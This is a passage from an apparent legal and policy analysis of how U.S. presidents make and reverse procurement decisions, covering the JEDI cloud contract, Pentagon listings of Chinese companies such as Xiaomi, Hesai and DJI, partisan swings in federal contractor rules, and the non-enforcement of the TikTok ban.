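The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, investigated the claim about Trump and published its findings two months later in its *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020). It interviewed 25 witnesses about possible White House influence. Pentagon lawyers told several of them not to discuss communications with the White House, citing the "presidential communications privilege", which keeps some of a president's consultations confidential. The White House later offered written answers, but it would not say how many questions it would allow and wanted to review the answers first. The inspector general declined the offer and reported that the office could not determine the full extent of the White House contacts.

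The evidence the inspector general did collect mostly favoured the government. Neither the White House nor senior Pentagon officials knew who most of the evaluators were, and no evaluator reported feeling pressure for or against a bidder. Courthouse News noted that Mattis and other senior officials did not recall talking with Trump about the contract, Amazon or Bezos, which fits poorly with the story told by Mattis's former aide. Amazon's rivals also had some reason to complain. The inspector general substantiated ethics allegations against Deap Ubhi, a Pentagon product manager whose job talks with Amazon had drawn a complaint from Senator Marco Rubio. After the award, the Pentagon improperly gave Amazon some of Microsoft's confidential information.

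Both sides claimed more than the investigation could support. In its *Statement on the DOD IG Report on JEDI Cloud Procurement*, the Pentagon said the investigators had found no White House influence on the career officials who chose the winner. Amazon replied that the White House's refusal to cooperate was a "blatant attempt" to avoid a meaningful review, according to The Washington Times (2020). It seems unlikely that anyone ordered the evaluators to mark Amazon down, but officials had briefed both the defence secretary and the White House on JEDI in the months before the award. Investigators could read the slides from those briefings, but several people who might have described the conversations could not answer their questions.

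### How Biden's Pentagon ended the dispute

The Pentagon re-examined the bids and chose Microsoft again in September 2020, but the injunction stayed in force. In January 2021 the department warned Congress that it might abandon JEDI if the court agreed to hear Amazon's claim about Trump, because the case would take too long, according to ETCentric's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI Contract, Reveals New Cloud Initiative*. That spring the court rejected requests from the Justice Department and Microsoft to dismiss Amazon's case. The Pentagon cancelled the contract about two months later, according to the law firm PilieroMazza's *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract, Takes New Direction on Cloud Procurement*.

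When it announced the cancellation on 6 July 2021, the Department of Defense (2021) cited "evolving requirements" and advances in the industry. These were reasonable grounds for dropping a three-year-old plan, but the January warning suggests that the lawsuit mattered at least as much. Cancelling allowed the new administration to avoid a long case about its predecessor's conduct without saying whether Amazon was right.

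The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability, a contract for more than one supplier. It first thought only Amazon and Microsoft could do the work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI, Looks to New Cloud Contract*. *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft, Amazon* (Nix and Capaccio, 2021) reported a plan to divide the work between them. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose those two along with Google and Oracle. The four compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The change of plan gave a share to Oracle, which had lost both of its protests.

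Amazon waited more than 20 months for the Pentagon to cancel Microsoft's contract and just over three years for a contract of its own. Biden's Pentagon took both decisions, but the court's injunction had made them possible. Without it, Microsoft would have had nearly a year to move military data onto its systems before Biden took office, and a new defence secretary would have found it much harder to start again.

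Amazon never recovered the revenue it might have earned as sole supplier, and even a company that wins a bid protest can recover only the cost of preparing its bid. It also never got a ruling on its main accusation, because the cancellation left the court with no award to review. Microsoft lost its contract, although the inspector general had found the selection process lawful. A future president suspected of steering a contract away from a critic can still claim the same privilege, and no judgment from the JEDI case prevents this.

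### Xiaomi's place on the list

The Xiaomi dispute began with Section 1237 of the defence act of October 1998, which required the Pentagon to list companies operating in the United States that belonged to the Chinese military. Congress widened the definition in 2004 to include companies linked to Chinese ministries and defence industries, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) recounted in a later case. The Pentagon was supposed to update the list every year but did not publish one until June 2020.

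Trump gave the list much greater force with Executive Order 13959, signed on 12 November 2020, nine days after the election he lost. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings in foreign property during a declared emergency. The order banned Americans from buying shares in any "Communist Chinese military company" on the Pentagon's list, and a January amendment gave existing investors 365 days to sell. The administration argued that China compels civilian companies to support its armed forces, so Americans who buy those companies' shares may be paying for weapons aimed at them. Many Democrats shared that concern.

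On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon added Xiaomi and eight other companies to its list of "Communist Chinese military companies", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2021). Xiaomi was then the world's third-largest smartphone maker. The Pentagon explained its decision only after the company sued, in a two-page memo that relied on two facts. A Chinese ministry had honoured Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and the company planned to invest in 5G networks and artificial intelligence, which modern armies also use.

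Biden's Justice Department defended the listing. It did not dispute that Xiaomi was free of Chinese military ownership and control, but argued that the company was "affiliated" with the military, citing dictionary definitions under which a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics" might be enough. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the company did not meet the legal definition. The memo had misquoted the law in a way that broadened it, and had not explained how its two facts showed that Xiaomi qualified. Contreras held that this was not enough, even with the deference that courts give on national security.

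He issued a preliminary injunction on 12 March, three days before the ban on buying Xiaomi's shares was to begin. The Treasury confirmed on 14 March that Americans could still trade the shares, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi’s Securities*. The injunction protected only Xiaomi, so the order still applied to other companies on the list.

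The new administration agreed in May to drop the listing rather than appeal or write a better memo, and on 20 May the two sides filed a joint proposed order in *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021). The court cancelled the listing five days later, a little over four months after the Pentagon had imposed it. Contreras's injunction had stopped the harm after eight weeks, but Xiaomi could not recover its financial losses because the law under which it sued does not allow damages against the government. Contreras had described the company's economic injury as "unrecoverable" when granting the injunction.

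### The programme that Biden kept

Biden kept the investment ban but rewrote its rules. On 3 June 2021, nine days after the court cancelled Xiaomi's listing, he signed Executive Order 14032, which continued the emergency Trump had declared. The order moved responsibility for the investment list from the Pentagon to the Treasury, which had long experience of defending sanctions in court. It also removed the need to prove that a company was affiliated with the Chinese military. The Treasury could now list a company for operating in China's defence sector or its surveillance technology sector, which Biden added because such technology was used in repression. The first list had 59 companies and did not include Xiaomi.

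Biden's new order corrected the weakness that Judge Contreras had exposed in Trump's ban, leaving Xiaomi's lawyers fewer grounds for a challenge. It also extended the ban to a new purpose, which gave the government broader authority, so Biden reused Trump's policy as well as reversing part of it.

The Pentagon continued to keep a separate list under section 1260H of the 2021 defence act, which Congress had passed over Trump's veto shortly before he left office. Because the act requires the list, Biden could not have ended it by revoking an executive order. The new section covers companies that contribute to China's "military-civil fusion" as well as those its military owns. The Pentagon must publish the list at least once a year until the end of 2030, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026).

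At first, a Section 1260H listing carried no immediate penalty, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, but it made the Treasury more likely to add a company to the investment ban. Congress has since barred listed companies from Pentagon and Homeland Security contracts and from many Energy Department grants and loans. In 2024 it widened the definition again and told the Pentagon to publish a reason for each listing.

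Administrations of both parties have added companies to the list. Biden's Pentagon added the drone maker DJI in October 2022 and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in January 2024. Trump's Pentagon added dozens more in June 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The list now covers some of China's largest companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and the carmaker BYD.

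### DJI, Hesai and WuXi in court

Judges were at first more willing to trust the Pentagon's later listings than they had been in Xiaomi's case. In July 2025, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld Hesai's place on the list in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense*, and that September he upheld DJI's. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit reversed the Hesai decision and part of the DJI decision within four days of each other, in unanimous opinions by Judge Bradley Garcia.

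Hesai's case shows that a delisting may do a company little good. By August 2024 the government's lawyers had concluded that they could not defend the original listing, according to a Financial Times story cited in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. In October Biden's Pentagon delisted the company and relisted it the same day, citing new evidence. Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, told Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week* that his side was "briefly elated, and then crushed".

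Judge Lin relied on the Hesai ruling in Anthropic's case. The D.C. Circuit found that the listing harmed Hesai's reputation and shut it out of government contracts, and that together these effects entitled the company to a chance to respond before the Pentagon relisted it. The Pentagon objected that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to the Chinese state. Garcia (2026) replied in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that Hesai already knew the Pentagon was watching it. But the court left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, partly because of security interests. The Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June.

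DJI lost on the same constitutional point because it argued that the label had largely driven it out of its trade, which was hard to believe when it still led the world market for drones. It did not properly make the argument that won Hesai's case, that the listing barred it from government contracts. The court also accepted that DJI probably received Chinese subsidies, since a state planning body had recognised it as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers".

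DJI did win one argument. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how the company contributes to China's defence industry, and the district judge had upheld the listing for reasons he assembled from other parts of the record. Garcia (2026) explained in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The district judge must now consider the classified explanation, which could still justify the listing.

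WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, did better. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026, and Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing on 7 August. He found factual faults in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Pentagon removed WuXi in November but kept the right to list it again on "additional or supplementary grounds", according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The administration that listed WuXi also removed it, so the company did not have to wait for a new president.

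| Company | Start of the harm | First success in court | End of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | October 2019 | Under 4 months | Over 20 months; Biden's Pentagon cancelled the contract |
| Xiaomi | January 2021 | 8 weeks | Over 4 months; the court cancelled the listing with the new administration's consent |
| DJI | October 2022 | 3 years and 10 months | The August 2026 ruling left it listed |
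| Hesai | January 2024 | 2 years and 6 months | The August 2026 ruling left it listed |
| WuXi AppTec | June 2026 | 2 months | 5 months; the Pentagon complied with the court |

The companies that got early injunctions fared much better than those that waited for a final judgment. DJI took two years to sue, and Hesai spent more than two years in litigation while the Pentagon issued new listings. DJI's lawyer told Todd that the company had lost contracts and recruits because of the label, and Tysse said Hesai's label had jeopardised a plan to manufacture in the United States. Neither a better explanation from the Pentagon nor a successful appeal would restore any of that business.

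### Why an American company's position is different

An exclusion under the supply chain laws, such as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, depends on what a supplier might do to its product. A listing under section 1260H depends instead on a company's ties to the Chinese state, so a later president could not add Palantir or SpaceX just because he disliked their owners. But Tysse argued that the Pentagon's interpretation of section 1260H could reach almost any technology company operating in China, "even American ones". The D.C. Circuit decided Hesai's case without settling that question.

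The investment ban is also hard to use against an American company, because the 1977 emergency law covers only threats wholly or largely from abroad. But the ban can hurt a foreign company more than losing Pentagon contracts, which Xiaomi hardly needed. Trump's order would have barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi, whereas Amazon kept its other customers and investors when it lost JEDI.

Amazon could also argue that the president was punishing it over a newspaper's coverage. Xiaomi had no comparable argument, because foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights and suspicion of the Chinese government was the list's stated purpose. The Chinese companies relied on ordinary rules about evidence, explanation and notice, which protected them when the Pentagon had prepared its case badly.

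Politics may matter even more than these legal differences. An American company has employees, investors and members of Congress who can press a new administration to reverse its predecessor, while a Chinese company has few such allies. A president who helps a Chinese company also risks looking weak on national security. The report that Hesai was coming off the list angered China hawks in Washington, and the Pentagon put the company back within hours of removing it. Biden dropped Xiaomi's listing after a judge had found it unlawful, which made it harder to defend than to drop.

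## Rules for federal contractors that change with each president

The Amazon and Xiaomi disputes each involved one decision and one change of president. Some rules for all federal contractors, by contrast, have been reversed almost every time the White House changed party since the early 1990s. Presidents of both parties have used such rules to tell contractors how to hire, pay and deal with unions. Federal contractors employ roughly a fifth of American workers, so a condition in their contracts can have much of the effect of a law without a vote in Congress.

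### The 1949 act and its limits

Most of these orders rest on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. Congress wrote it to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. It lets the president set any policy consistent with the act that he "considers necessary" to carry it out. Congress did not specify how closely a rule about wages, unions or discrimination must relate to economy and efficiency, so judges have had to decide.

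The leading case arose from Jimmy Carter's fight against inflation. In November 1978 he set voluntary limits on price and wage increases, then told agencies to deny contracts above $5 million to companies that exceeded them, a rule officials expected to cover about $50 billion of purchases. Labour unions sued, and Chief Judge Wright (1979), in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn*, upheld the programme for a 6–3 majority of the D.C. Circuit. He found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the order and the goals of economy and efficiency because lower inflation would hold down the government's own costs. He accepted that an agency might sometimes have to turn away the lowest bidder, but reasoned that Carter could reasonably expect to save more elsewhere.

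Wright's reasoning gives presidents wide latitude, since almost any policy that helps the economy will eventually lower the government's bills. He insisted, however, that the ruling was not a "blank check".

Judges have still stopped some orders. Covington's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) describes a case involving Liberty Mutual, which sold workers' compensation insurance to federal contractors but had no direct part in federal procurement. The court held that the Procurement Act did not let the government apply its contractor anti-discrimination rules to the insurer.

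In March 1995 Bill Clinton barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawfully striking workers. The Department of Justice had approved the order because Clinton found that it would make procurement more efficient. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich*, Judge Silberman (1996) held for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel that the order conflicted with federal labour law, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. In its request for a rehearing, the government argued that the Procurement Act overrides other statutes. The judges replied, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that the government had already conceded the opposite.

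Business groups accused Clinton of trying to win political support from unions, according to Deseret News' *Ruling a Blow to Striking Workers*. The court could decide the case without considering his motives, by comparing his order with the labour statute. The D.C. Circuit (2003) later explained that labour law limits even government purchasing when the government uses its contracts to regulate employers rather than simply to buy what it needs. The same decision upheld George W. Bush's order on union-dues notices.

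In September 2021, Joe Biden issued the most sweeping contractor rule, which required people working on federal contracts to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three appeals courts upheld injunctions against it, largely because a medical requirement for millions of workers seemed too far removed from ordinary purchasing. The Ninth Circuit sided with Biden, but he withdrew the rule in May 2023, before the Supreme Court had settled the disagreement. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (2024) found that most appeals courts still read the Procurement Act broadly, and attributed some of the recent scepticism to the vaccine rule's unusual reach.

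### Six orders on one hiring rule

When an agency changes the company that cleans or guards a federal building, the new company may want to bring its own staff. Clinton ordered such companies to offer jobs to the previous company's workers first. Supporters say experienced workers keep a service running smoothly. Opponents say a company should choose its own employees, particularly if it won the contract by promising to do the work differently.

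The rule also matters to unions because, under federal labour law, a new contractor that hires most of its workforce from a unionised predecessor must usually bargain with the same union. This helps explain why the rule has eventually changed each time the presidency has switched parties since 1994.

| President | Date of order | What the order did | Labor Department rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | October 1994 | Created the duty for building services | In force from 1997 |
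| George W. Bush | February 2001 | Revoked it | Rescinded in 2001 |
| Barack Obama | January 2009 | Restored it and extended it to other services | In force from January 2013 |
| Donald Trump | October 2019 | Revoked it | Rescinded in January 2020 |
| Joe Biden | November 2021 | Restored it | In force from February 2024 |
| Donald Trump | January 2025 | Revoked it | Rescinded in December 2025 |

Each Democratic president needed two to four years to turn his order into working rules, but a Republican successor could end the duty in a day. As a result, the rules were in force for only about 11 of the 32 years after Clinton's order, and Biden's version lasted less than a year.

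Trump revoked the duty for the second time in January 2025, in the same order that cancelled Biden's AI order. Businesses had disliked the duty and widely expected him to end it, according to MacDonald, Baskin and Paretti in *Incoming Administration Rescinds “Right of First Refusal” Requirements for Certain Employees*. In 2019 he had given agencies detailed instructions for removing Obama's version. This time, Crowell & Moring expected agencies to remove the clause from existing contracts as well as leave it out of new ones, according to its article *Executive Order Underpinning SCA Contractors’ Right of First Refusal Rescinded*. The Department of Labor (2025) removed its regulations on 22 December, eleven months after the revocation. No president has restored the duty since, but the authority behind it is intact.

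These rules somewhat resemble partisan capture because they benefit groups that support the party in power. But they apply to every contractor of a given kind, including those that gave money to the president's campaign. A cleaning company could comply with Biden's rule and keep its contracts whatever its owner thought of him, so the changes from one president to the next look more like ordinary policy.

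### The union rule that Trump kept

Project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions for a whole construction site before anyone is hired, followed a similar course until 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements and Executive Order 14063* (2026) traces the policy from George H. W. Bush, whose 1992 order barred agencies from requiring them. Clinton revoked that order and later encouraged the agreements, George W. Bush told agencies to be neutral, and Obama encouraged them again. Biden went further in February 2022, generally requiring an agreement with at least one union on federal projects worth $35 million or more.

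Nonunion builders sued over Biden's project labor rule and expected Trump to drop it when he returned to office. Instead, his budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies in June 2025 that it remained in effect. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule* (2026) called the case a rare instance of his administration defending a Biden rule in court. Trump had courted construction workers and other union members in his campaign, which may explain why his administration defended this one.

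Trump's lawyers defended Biden's project labor rule by arguing that the Procurement Act gives presidents "broad and flexible authority", according to Bloomberg Government's *Eleventh Cir. to Weigh Trump Defense of Biden Project Labor Rule*. They won in April 2026. In *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration*, Chief Judge Pryor (2026) wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that an order need only be consistent with the act and be one the president considers necessary to carry it out.

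Pryor's first condition depends heavily on the president's own judgment, so it is easier for the government to meet than Wright's requirement of a close nexus. Pryor also held that the court's 2022 ruling against the vaccine rule applied only to vaccines. But he stressed that labour agreements are closely connected to how contractors manage their workers, and that Biden's order allowed exceptions. One of the three judges, Nancy Abudu, wrote separately that the court's view of presidential power should be limited to the arguments and evidence in this case. In June, the builders asked the full court to rehear the case.

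The administration gained a union rule from this case. A broad reading of the act would also help Trump defend his order on contractors' diversity programmes, which he had issued under the same act a month before the ruling.

### Obama's "blacklisting" rule

Obama's Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order of July 2014 ended differently because Congress became involved. A company bidding for a contract worth more than $500,000 would have had to disclose its violations over the previous three years of 14 federal labour laws, and equivalent state laws, covering wages, safety, discrimination and union rights. Officials would have considered this record when deciding whether the bidder was responsible enough to receive public money, and the winner would have had to update its disclosures every six months. The order also required clearer pay slips and, on larger contracts, stopped employers from making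 workers agree in advance to private arbitration of discrimination and sexual assault claims.

The Congressional Research Service's *Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces Order* (2015) notes that Obama relied on the Procurement Act and its goals of economy and efficiency to justify the order. His argument had some merit, since a contractor that cheats its workers or ignores safety rules may also deliver poor work.

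Critics of the order called it the blacklisting rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces Executive Order* explains that they feared it would in effect bar companies from federal work without the formal process for excluding a contractor. Their best point was that an agency's initial finding would have counted as a violation. A company would have had to report the finding even while contesting it, so an official could have held against the company an accusation that later proved wrong.

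Contractors' associations sued in Texas. On 24 October 2016, the day before the rules were due to take effect, Judge Marcia Crone blocked the disclosure and arbitration requirements nationwide but left in place the requirement for clearer pay slips. She found that Congress had already chosen the penalties for breaking each labour law, and that Obama could not add another through procurement. She also found that making companies publicise unproven allegations against themselves probably violated the First Amendment.

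An appeal might have revived the rest, but Trump won the election two weeks later. The new Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn the procurement regulation that carried out Obama's order. The House voted by 236 to 187 and the Senate by 49 to 48, and Trump signed the resolution on 27 March 2017. The resolution cancelled the whole regulation, so the pay-slip requirement disappeared too.

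Trump also revoked Obama's order that day. If that had been the only change, Biden could have reissued the order in 2021 and told agencies to write new rules, as he did for the duty to offer jobs. But Congress's repeal barred agencies from issuing much the same rules without a new law, and a president cannot lift a statutory bar by order. Biden never brought the Fair Pay rule back.

Courts have not settled how different a new rule must be to avoid the bar, so a president could try requiring companies to disclose only final judgments against them. Officials can still consider a bidder's record of integrity before awarding a contract. A Democratic Congress in 2029 could use the same method only against contractor regulations from the last months of Trump's term.

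### From affirmative action to diversity certifications

Lyndon Johnson signed the most durable of these rules, Executive Order 11246, in September 1965. It barred federal contractors from discriminating by race, creed, colour or national origin, and required "affirmative action", meaning active efforts to recruit and promote people whom employers had often shut out. Johnson added sex in 1967, and Obama added sexual orientation and gender identity in 2014. Larger contractors had to write annual plans and set hiring goals where they employed fewer women or minorities than expected from the available workforce, although the rules forbade rigid quotas. The Labor Department audited the plans and could seek to bar violators from federal work.

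The order gained court approval early. Under Richard Nixon, the Labor Department required bidders for construction work around Philadelphia to submit affirmative action programmes. Contractors sued, and in 1971 the Third Circuit upheld the plan. In Kahn, Wright quoted the court's reasoning that suppliers could raise the government's costs and delay its projects by "excluding from the labor pool available minority workmen".

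Trump revoked Johnson's order on 21 January 2025, his second day back in office, through Executive Order 14173. The new order requires every federal contractor and grant recipient to certify that none of its DEI programmes breaks federal anti-discrimination law, and to agree that its compliance with those laws is "material" to the government's decision to pay.

That last term invokes the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. Normally the government must prove that the falsehood mattered to its decision to pay, and the contract term is meant to make that easier to prove. Private whistleblowers, such as dissatisfied employees, can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so a case can start without an official deciding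 to bring one.

In March 2026 Trump issued a second order, aimed at contractors and based on the Procurement Act. The Federal Register's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026) sets out a clause in which contractors promise not to treat people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, promotion, contracting or training. They must also open their records to the agency and report subcontractors that may have broken the rule. A contractor that breaks the rule can lose the contract and become ineligible for others. According to McDermott (2026), agencies had to put the clause in new solicitations from 24 April and add it to existing contracts by 24 July, with some discretion over contracts ending this year.

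Trump justified the clause with almost the same economic argument that the Third Circuit had accepted for affirmative action in 1971. According to his order, diversity programmes raise costs by "reducing the pool of available labor", and contractors pass those costs on to the government. His predecessors had used this power to make companies pay attention to race, and Trump used it to stop companies from doing so. Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order 14398 Targets Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities in Federal Contracts* cites that ruling as one of the precedents for such conditions.

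Trump had tried something similar in September 2020, when he barred contractors from giving employees certain kinds of training about race and sex. A judge in California blocked much of that order in December, and Biden revoked it on his first day in office.

### The current lawsuits

The government mainly defends the new orders by arguing that they forbid only what is already illegal. Federal law protects white and male workers from discrimination, as it does everyone else, and the government need not pay companies that break it. Opponents reply that the administration regards many lawful programmes as illegal, and that companies will abandon them rather than risk triple damages.

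The government has been winning in court so far. Judge Adam Abelson of the federal court in Maryland blocked the main parts of the 2025 orders soon after Trump signed them, but the Fourth Circuit suspended his injunction and then vacated it in February 2026. In *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump* (Diaz, 2026), the appeals court agreed that the certification forced the plaintiffs into a hard choice between changing their programmes, signing and risking a false certification, and giving up the money. But it ruled against them because they had challenged the order as a whole, whose words required only that they obey existing law, and nobody has a First Amendment right to run an illegal programme.

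Chief Judge Albert Diaz, an Obama appointee, added in a separate opinion that the evidence suggested "a more sinister story", which included officials ending useful programmes because of keywords. A company can still sue if an agency misreads discrimination law in the company's case, but it would have to defend itself with its contracts at stake, which many companies will not want to do.

Academic and contractor groups challenged the March 2026 order on 20 April, according to Blank Rome's *New Suit Seeks to Enjoin EO 14398*. Democracy Forward, which represents the plaintiffs, describes the order in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) as a break with the government's historic support for diversity "as an Economic Good". Abelson heard this case too, and on 14 October he refused to block the order. He found that it prohibited only intentional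 discrimination that was already unlawful, Wiessner reported in *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (2026). Democracy Forward took some comfort from the ruling because he also said that the clause covered only a company's work on the contract in question.

Nineteen Democratic-led states and Washington, DC, have filed a separate suit in the same court. Their attorneys general argue that contractors have to guess which activities the government may penalise (Miller, 2026, *Lawsuit targets Trump administration’s anti-DEI federal contract policies*). The states want the court to vacate the steps agencies have taken to carry out the order (Law360, *States Seek Win Over Trump Admin In DEI Contracts Dispute*). The government has asked the judge to dismiss the case.

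The Justice Department has already settled with the consulting firm Deloitte and with Lockheed Martin over their diversity practices, in cases that private whistleblowers began, according to Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role*. Lockheed had promised to follow Trump's direction in the Anthropic dispute, so its settlement is some evidence that loyalty doesn't protect a company. But a general rule can still serve partisan capture if officials enforce it mainly against companies they dislike. The March order tells officials to identify industries that pose a "particular risk", and the attorney general can choose which cases to pursue. The Federal Communications Commission cited the 2025 orders when it announced an investigation of Comcast NBCUniversal, whose news coverage Trump has often attacked.

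A Democratic president could use the certifications without issuing a new order. The 2025 contract term covers compliance with all federal anti-discrimination laws, including those that protect women and racial minorities. The government usually has at least six years to sue under the False Claims Act, so a new attorney general in 2029 could bring cases over certifications made to the Trump administration, and might read the anti-discrimination laws very differently.

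### What helped some rules last

Court approval made Johnson's order easier to keep, since companies could no longer hope that a judge would cancel it. But the same authority that lets a president issue such an order lets a later president replace it. The Tenth Circuit upheld Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025. Trump revoked the wage order two months later.

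Support in both parties mattered more. Nixon's officials strengthened affirmative action, and later Republican presidents before Trump left Johnson's order in place. The most serious threat to it in those years came in 1985, when Reagan's attorney general, Edwin Meese, wanted to remove its hiring goals. Reagan's labour secretary and many Republicans in Congress objected, and Reagan dropped the proposal. By 2025 most elected Republicans opposed such programmes. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions also made it easier to argue that employers' programmes were unlawful.

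The National Association of Manufacturers had wanted to keep the order in 1985 as well. By then, large companies had spent years building personnel departments, records and recruitment schemes around it, and a single federal standard gave them some protection against discrimination suits. A company that has already paid to comply has less to gain from repeal, and may even prefer a rule that is expensive for its smaller competitors. Such support did not stop Trump from revoking the order forty years later.

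Presidents sometimes make allowances for investments that contractors made under earlier rules. George W. Bush amended his 2001 order on project labour agreements so that agreements already in effect could continue. Congress can protect those investments better by writing the rules into law. Federal contractors must still make special efforts to recruit disabled people and certain veterans because laws passed in the 1970s require it. Trump could revoke Johnson's order on race and sex on his own, but he would need Congress to repeal those laws.

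## TikTok: a ban ordered, revoked, enacted and not enforced

Even a law passed by Congress depends on the president to enforce it. In 2020 Trump tried to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, by executive order, and Biden revoked the order the next year. Congress then passed its own ban, which took effect the day before Trump returned to office. By then Trump wanted to keep the app running, and he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law.

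American officials distrusted TikTok because its owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. Chinese law can oblige the company to help the state's intelligence services, which might want to collect Americans' personal data or influence which videos they see. Politicians in both parties shared this concern, although Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, notes that the public has seen little evidence of Chinese data harvesting.

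### The two orders of August 2020

Trump's first order, on 6 August 2020, directed the Commerce Department to stop American companies from dealing with ByteDance. It relied on the 1977 emergency law that he later used to ban investment in Chinese military companies. His second order, on 14 August, relied on a foreign investment law and gave ByteDance 90 days to sell TikTok's American business.

Judges blocked the first order before it could shut the app down. The emergency law does not let a president restrict personal communications or the exchange of material such as films and photographs. In September Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, held that these exceptions probably protected TikTok. A judge in Pennsylvania issued a broader injunction in October, after three video creators sued to protect their income. The Justice Department appealed Nichols's decision in late December, shortly before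 Trump left office, as The Verge Today (2020) reported.

Biden revoked the first order in June 2021 and told the Commerce Department to assess foreign apps case by case, but left the second order in place. TikTok had sued over the second order, and the two sides put that lawsuit on hold while they negotiated safeguards for Americans' data. The talks failed, but the lawsuit stayed on hold through the rest of Biden's term. In November 2025 Trump's Justice Department asked the court to keep it on hold for another 60 days, according to MLex's *US DOJ asks court to continue abeyance in TikTok suit against CFIUS* (2025).

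### How the 2024 law works

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act passed the House 360 to 58 and the Senate 79 to 18 as part of a larger package. Biden signed it on 24 April 2024. The exceptions in the emergency law that had defeated Trump's first order did not restrict Congress, because they limit only a president using that law.

The Act restricts the American companies that TikTok relies on. From 19 January 2025, it barred app stores from offering TikTok or its updates in the United States, and hosting companies from storing or delivering it there. Watching TikTok remains legal. A company that violates the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accesses, maintains or updates the app as a result (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

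ByteDance could lift the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which requires the president to find that no foreign adversary still controls the app and that the deal rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former Chinese affiliates. Under the Act, such a relationship includes sharing data or cooperating to run the algorithm that recommends videos. Foreign owners may keep a stake of less than 20 per cent.

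The president could also extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, he had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding agreements to complete it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Under its terms, the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations and pursue those he or she finds, but "may" bring a case in court, so the wording can be cited both for and against a duty to enforce. A president may apply the Act to other apps, according to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*, but only to those under a foreign adversary's control, so a Democratic president could not use it against Elon Musk's social network X.

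TikTok argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban in December 2024, with separate opinions by Ginsburg and Srinivasan (2024). On 17 January, two days before the deadline, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that the ban was a lawful way to keep China from collecting Americans' data. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the fear of propaganda would have justified the ban on its own.

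### Twelve hours of compliance

The ban worked for about twelve hours. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and Oracle and Akamai stopped hosting and delivering its videos. TikTok also shut out its American users, although the law did not strictly require this. The Biden administration had already said it would leave the next step to Trump.

Trump had promised during his campaign to save TikTok. On 19 January, still president-elect, he urged the companies to restore service and promised to protect them from liability. Oracle and Akamai restored service that evening, while Apple and Google waited. According to Lawfare, Oracle and Akamai reportedly acted because Trump's campaign had assured them that they would face no penalty.

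On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He signed four more delays that year, on 4 April, 19 June, 16 September and 25 September. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou 2026), a filing in a lawsuit over TikTok's sale, argues that none of the orders contained the certifications the Act requires. The delays lasted about a year in total, four times as long as Congress had allowed.

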